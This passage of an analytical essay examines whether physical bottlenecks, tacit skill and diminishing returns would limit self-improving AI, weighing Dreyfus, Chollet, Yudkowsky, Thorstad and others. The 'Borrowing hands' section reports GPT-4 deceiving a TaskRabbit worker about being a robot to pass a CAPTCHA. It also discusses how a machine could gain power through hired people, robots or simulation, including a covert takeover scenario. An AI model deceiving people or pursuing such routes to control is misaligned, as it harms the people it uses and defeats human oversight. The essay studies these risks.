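A research project that would take people ten years, including one year of hands-on laboratory work, has *f* = 0.1. If a machine does everything else 1,000 times faster, nine years of work shrink to about three days. The laboratory work still takes a year, so the overall gain is about 9.9. Even a machine that thought infinitely fast could not raise the gain above 10. The philosopher David Thorstad uses the same figures, nine-tenths and ten times, to discuss self-improving AI in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024).

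The result changes a great deal as the slow share shrinks:

| Share at human speed (*f*) | Gain if the rest is 10 times faster | Gain if the rest is 1,000 times faster | Greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

The faster a machine thinks, the more it benefits from avoiding or speeding up physical work. If it thinks ten times faster than people, cutting the slow, physical share of a task from 10% to 1% less than doubles the overall speedup. If it thinks 1,000 times faster, the same cut multiplies the speedup by about nine.

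Several changes could shorten the laboratory work without any new bodily skill. If ten teams could divide the laboratory year between them and work at the same time, it would take about five weeks, and the gain would rise from 9.9 to about 92. Better planning would also help, since a machine that chose its experiments well might need only a tenth as many. The laser builders could have skipped most of their failed attempts if they had understood why the wire mattered.

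For some steps, neither method works. Ten teams of doctors can't find out in five weeks how a patient will be after a year. Bodies heal and diseases develop slowly, so a machine with perfect surgical skills would have to wait just as long.

If all research sped up tenfold, a century of progress would take ten years. A slow step that makes up 10% of the work would rule out the most extreme forecasts, but the machine's effects would still be large.

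### The case that the limits hold

In 2012 Dreyfus applied his criticism of early AI to the singularity, the idea that self-improving machines will soon far surpass human beings. He again accused AI researchers of the first-step fallacy, a term he credited to Bar-Hillel. Someone who climbs a hill, he wrote, has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on. He saw no reason to think that AI was making progress towards human intelligence, or that AI with human intelligence was possible at all. He also thought that people who hoped to live forever as digital information had replaced religion with technology, and would do better to face their mortality.

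Dreyfus was right that one success does not guarantee the next. A machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis might still be unable to run a laboratory. This is a reason to withhold a prediction, but it is not evidence that machines will fail. Researchers can now test many of the relevant abilities directly, from persuasion to handling objects, instead of inferring them from results in mathematics. A machine could also acquire several of Bostrom's powers without matching people at everything.

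According to a summary quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" that a person's brain is one part of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture. He thought that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation. He concluded that our surroundings now limit what we can do more than our brains do, so a better brain on its own would not achieve much. He doubted that a newborn human brain put into an octopus would even learn to move the octopus's arms.

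The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He accepted that the part of the brain that controls movement might never adapt to eight arms, but he thought that people sitting at a console could learn to operate an octopus-like robot, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes. In his view, general reasoning can make up for a body that evolution did not provide. On culture, he pointed out that AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, became far better than any person in three days without using human games, and that human civilisation had no teacher either.

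Chollet had also appealed to a theorem that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when we average over every possible problem. He inferred that intelligence is always specialised for particular surroundings. Yudkowsky answered with an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

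After 150 heads and 75 tails, for example, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 151/227, or about 67%. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than one that always predicts 67%. It would be useless in a world where the past was no guide to the future, and the no-free-lunch theorem includes all such worlds in its average. Our world isn't like that, so some methods can be much more general than others in practice.

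Yudkowsky's argument about generality is more convincing than Chollet's. His example from go is less convincing about the physical world, because a program can play millions of games of go inside a computer, whereas a chemist has to wait for each reaction. To that extent, Chollet's point about surroundings still holds. But unlike his octopus, which was cut off from civilisation, language models learn from a large part of what people have written, and companies connect them to the websites and software that people use.

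Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but questions how fast they could improve after that. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the United States, each inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He expects self-improving machines to face the same difficulty, along with shortages of energy and materials. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

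However, harder problems need not slow a machine down if its ability to solve them grows faster than their difficulty. Suppose a machine takes 12 months to double its research speed, and each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. After the first doubling it works twice as fast, so the next takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months and the one after that takes less than seven. If each doubling took three times as much work as the last, the next two would take 18 and 27 months. So diminishing returns slow progress only if difficulty grows faster than ability, and nobody knows whether it will.

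Physical work can limit the speed of doublings even in the favourable case. If each doubling also required three months to make new chips, no doubling could take less than three months, however clever the machine became. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger than his argument about fishing because it requires only that some necessary step stays slow, not that any skill is permanently out of reach.

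In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast it affects people's lives. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. Kapoor and colleagues treat this delay as a problem to work on, and ask whether trials could be made faster. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

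This argument applies mainly to economic productivity and to technology that people have to adopt. It applies much less to hacking, which needs nobody's approval. A machine working in secret would not wait for a regulator either, but it would still need patients and time to test whether a drug worked.

### Borrowing hands

A machine that lacks a physical skill may be able to get someone else to use theirs. In 2023 OpenAI described a test in which GPT-4 had to get past one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. With some help from the researchers, it asked a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve the puzzle. The worker jokingly asked if it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

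People already direct work that they cannot do themselves. The head of an airline need not be able to land a plane, and a physicist can plan an experiment that a technician carries out. Collins's interactional expertise, gained by talking to specialists, is enough for this kind of cooperation. If a machine can acquire that expertise too, it can employ people who have the tacit knowledge it lacks. They would also contribute their judgement, and could tell the machine when something looked wrong.

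Employees have drawbacks for a machine seeking control. They work at human speed, so the bottleneck formula applies to them. They can also refuse, make mistakes or go to the police, and the machine would have to keep them alive and reasonably cooperative. In the takeover that *Superintelligence 8* outlines, a machine prepares in secret and then acts openly, perhaps starting by killing all humans. A machine that depended on human hands could not kill everyone without cutting off its own supply of chips and electricity. A permanent lack of bodily skill would therefore make that outcome much less likely, but a machine could still gain power through people.

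Robots would remove this dependence. In 1998 Bostrom thought existing technology could easily supply a machine with cameras, touch sensors and robot limbs, though he was too optimistic about touch. Robots still fail at many everyday tasks, but they are improving quickly enough that these failures are weak evidence of a lasting limit. Robots also don't need to be as versatile as people. A laboratory can make the work easier for a clumsy machine by putting its chemicals in standard containers and marking every shelf.

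Simulation can replace some physical work. Car makers can crash many simulated cars for each real one because they understand how metal bends. A simulation of the TEA laser that treated every wire as a perfect connection would have predicted that the failed lasers should work, but one that calculated the electric and magnetic fields around the wires would have revealed the fault, even if no one had suspected it. Where scientists don't know the underlying laws well enough, as with much of human disease, they still have to check simulated results against real ones.

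Brain emulation would be a more radical solution, if engineers could overcome the practical obstacles. An emulation of an experienced laser physicist should include her tacit knowledge without anyone writing it down, though the emulation would still need robot hands to build anything. Bostrom argued that once the first emulation existed, engineers could improve it quickly, perhaps by simplifying it so that it ran faster. Thorstad finds this plausible for the early improvements, but sees no reason to expect progress to continue until it produced a superintelligence.

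None of these methods is certain to work for every skill. But a machine's lack of a technician's touch would limit its technology research only if people also refused to help it, robots remained inadequate, and simulation failed at the steps that matter.

### Authority without judgement

If machines remained poor at judgement, that could itself make them dangerous, as the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in an essay for the website Edge. He dismissed the singularity as something like an urban legend, and wrote that the real danger was "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

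Dennett thought people would have a sensible reason for each step towards this. If a program diagnoses illness more reliably than doctors do, a doctor who ignores it puts patients at risk, and Dennett thought using it would be a moral duty. But people tend to overestimate how much such programs understand, and so trust them with decisions the programs were never designed to make. People also lose skills they stop using, which makes it harder for them to notice the program's mistakes or take over again.

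A machine may hold power because people gave it power, whatever its abilities. Bostrom's superpowers are abilities that a machine could use to overcome resistance. A program that decides who gets a hospital bed needs none of them if the hospital has told its staff to follow the program's decisions. A lack of background understanding makes such a program more dangerous, because it may not detect that a case is unusual.

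Wan and colleagues' statistical model illustrates how this could go wrong. It relies on how often nurses choose to make extra observations. A hospital impressed by the results might decide that it needed fewer experienced nurses. The remaining staff would then have less time to recheck patients who worried them, and the model would lose the information that had made it useful.
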